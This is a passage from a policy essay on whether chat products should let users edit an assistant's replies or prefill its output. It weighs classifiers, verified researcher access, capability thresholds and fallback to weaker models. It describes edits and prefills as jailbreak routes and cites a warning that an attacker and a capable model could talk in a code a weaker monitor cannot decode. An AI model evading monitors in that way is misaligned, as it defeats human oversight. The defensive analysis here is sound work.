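A classifier would have to check the model's next reply as well as the edit, because an attacker's edit can look harmless. Cunningham and colleagues' newer classifiers flagged one exchange in 2,000. At that rate, a novelist who made 40 edits a day would be flagged about once every 50 days. The rate for edited conversations could be higher.

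Those classifiers would not block requests for help with a phone scam, but that gap matters less if jailbreaks for such requests take ten minutes anyway. Attacks that the classifier can't decode are a harder problem. The UK AI Security Institute warns that an attacker and a capable model might communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't decode.

Format-only prefills would be safer if only the provider could decide which ones to allow. An opening brace doesn't express agreement to help, but if developers could add their own tags or field names, an attacker could put words of agreement in them. A short list of braces, brackets and standard tags would help the organizations that can't use structured outputs on Anthropic's Fable models, but it wouldn't help developers who need to continue an unfinished paragraph.

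Verified access could restore full editing, but only for people who can prove who they are and why they need it. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* points out that OpenAI and Google each already run more than one API, so a separate one for advanced users is feasible. Even the forum critic thought strong protection for the public combined with unrestricted models for researchers would probably pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Criminals could steal or buy verified accounts, though this would be harder if companies shared lists of stolen credit cards and known bad actors, as Sanders proposes. A university laboratory could probably get approval more easily than someone who writes fiction at home.

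The open-weight objection most directly supports restricting edits only on the most capable models. A provider could allow edits on any model no more capable than the best open-weight one, since an attacker would gain little by using it instead. Anthropic's current rules only partly match this approach, because they depend on a model's version and apply to small new models as well as large ones.

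Anthropic already uses a weaker model as a fallback. Simon Willison notes on his software and AI blog that when Fable 5's safeguards flag a request about biology or hacking, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. Anthropic had also planned to secretly limit Fable's help with building advanced AI, but after an outcry it apologized and made those cases visible to users too.

A chat product could openly move a conversation to an older, weaker model whenever the user rewrites one of the assistant's replies. It would have to keep the conversation there to prevent attacks that rely on switching models. A novelist who fixed a line in a reply would then have to finish the scene with the weaker model.
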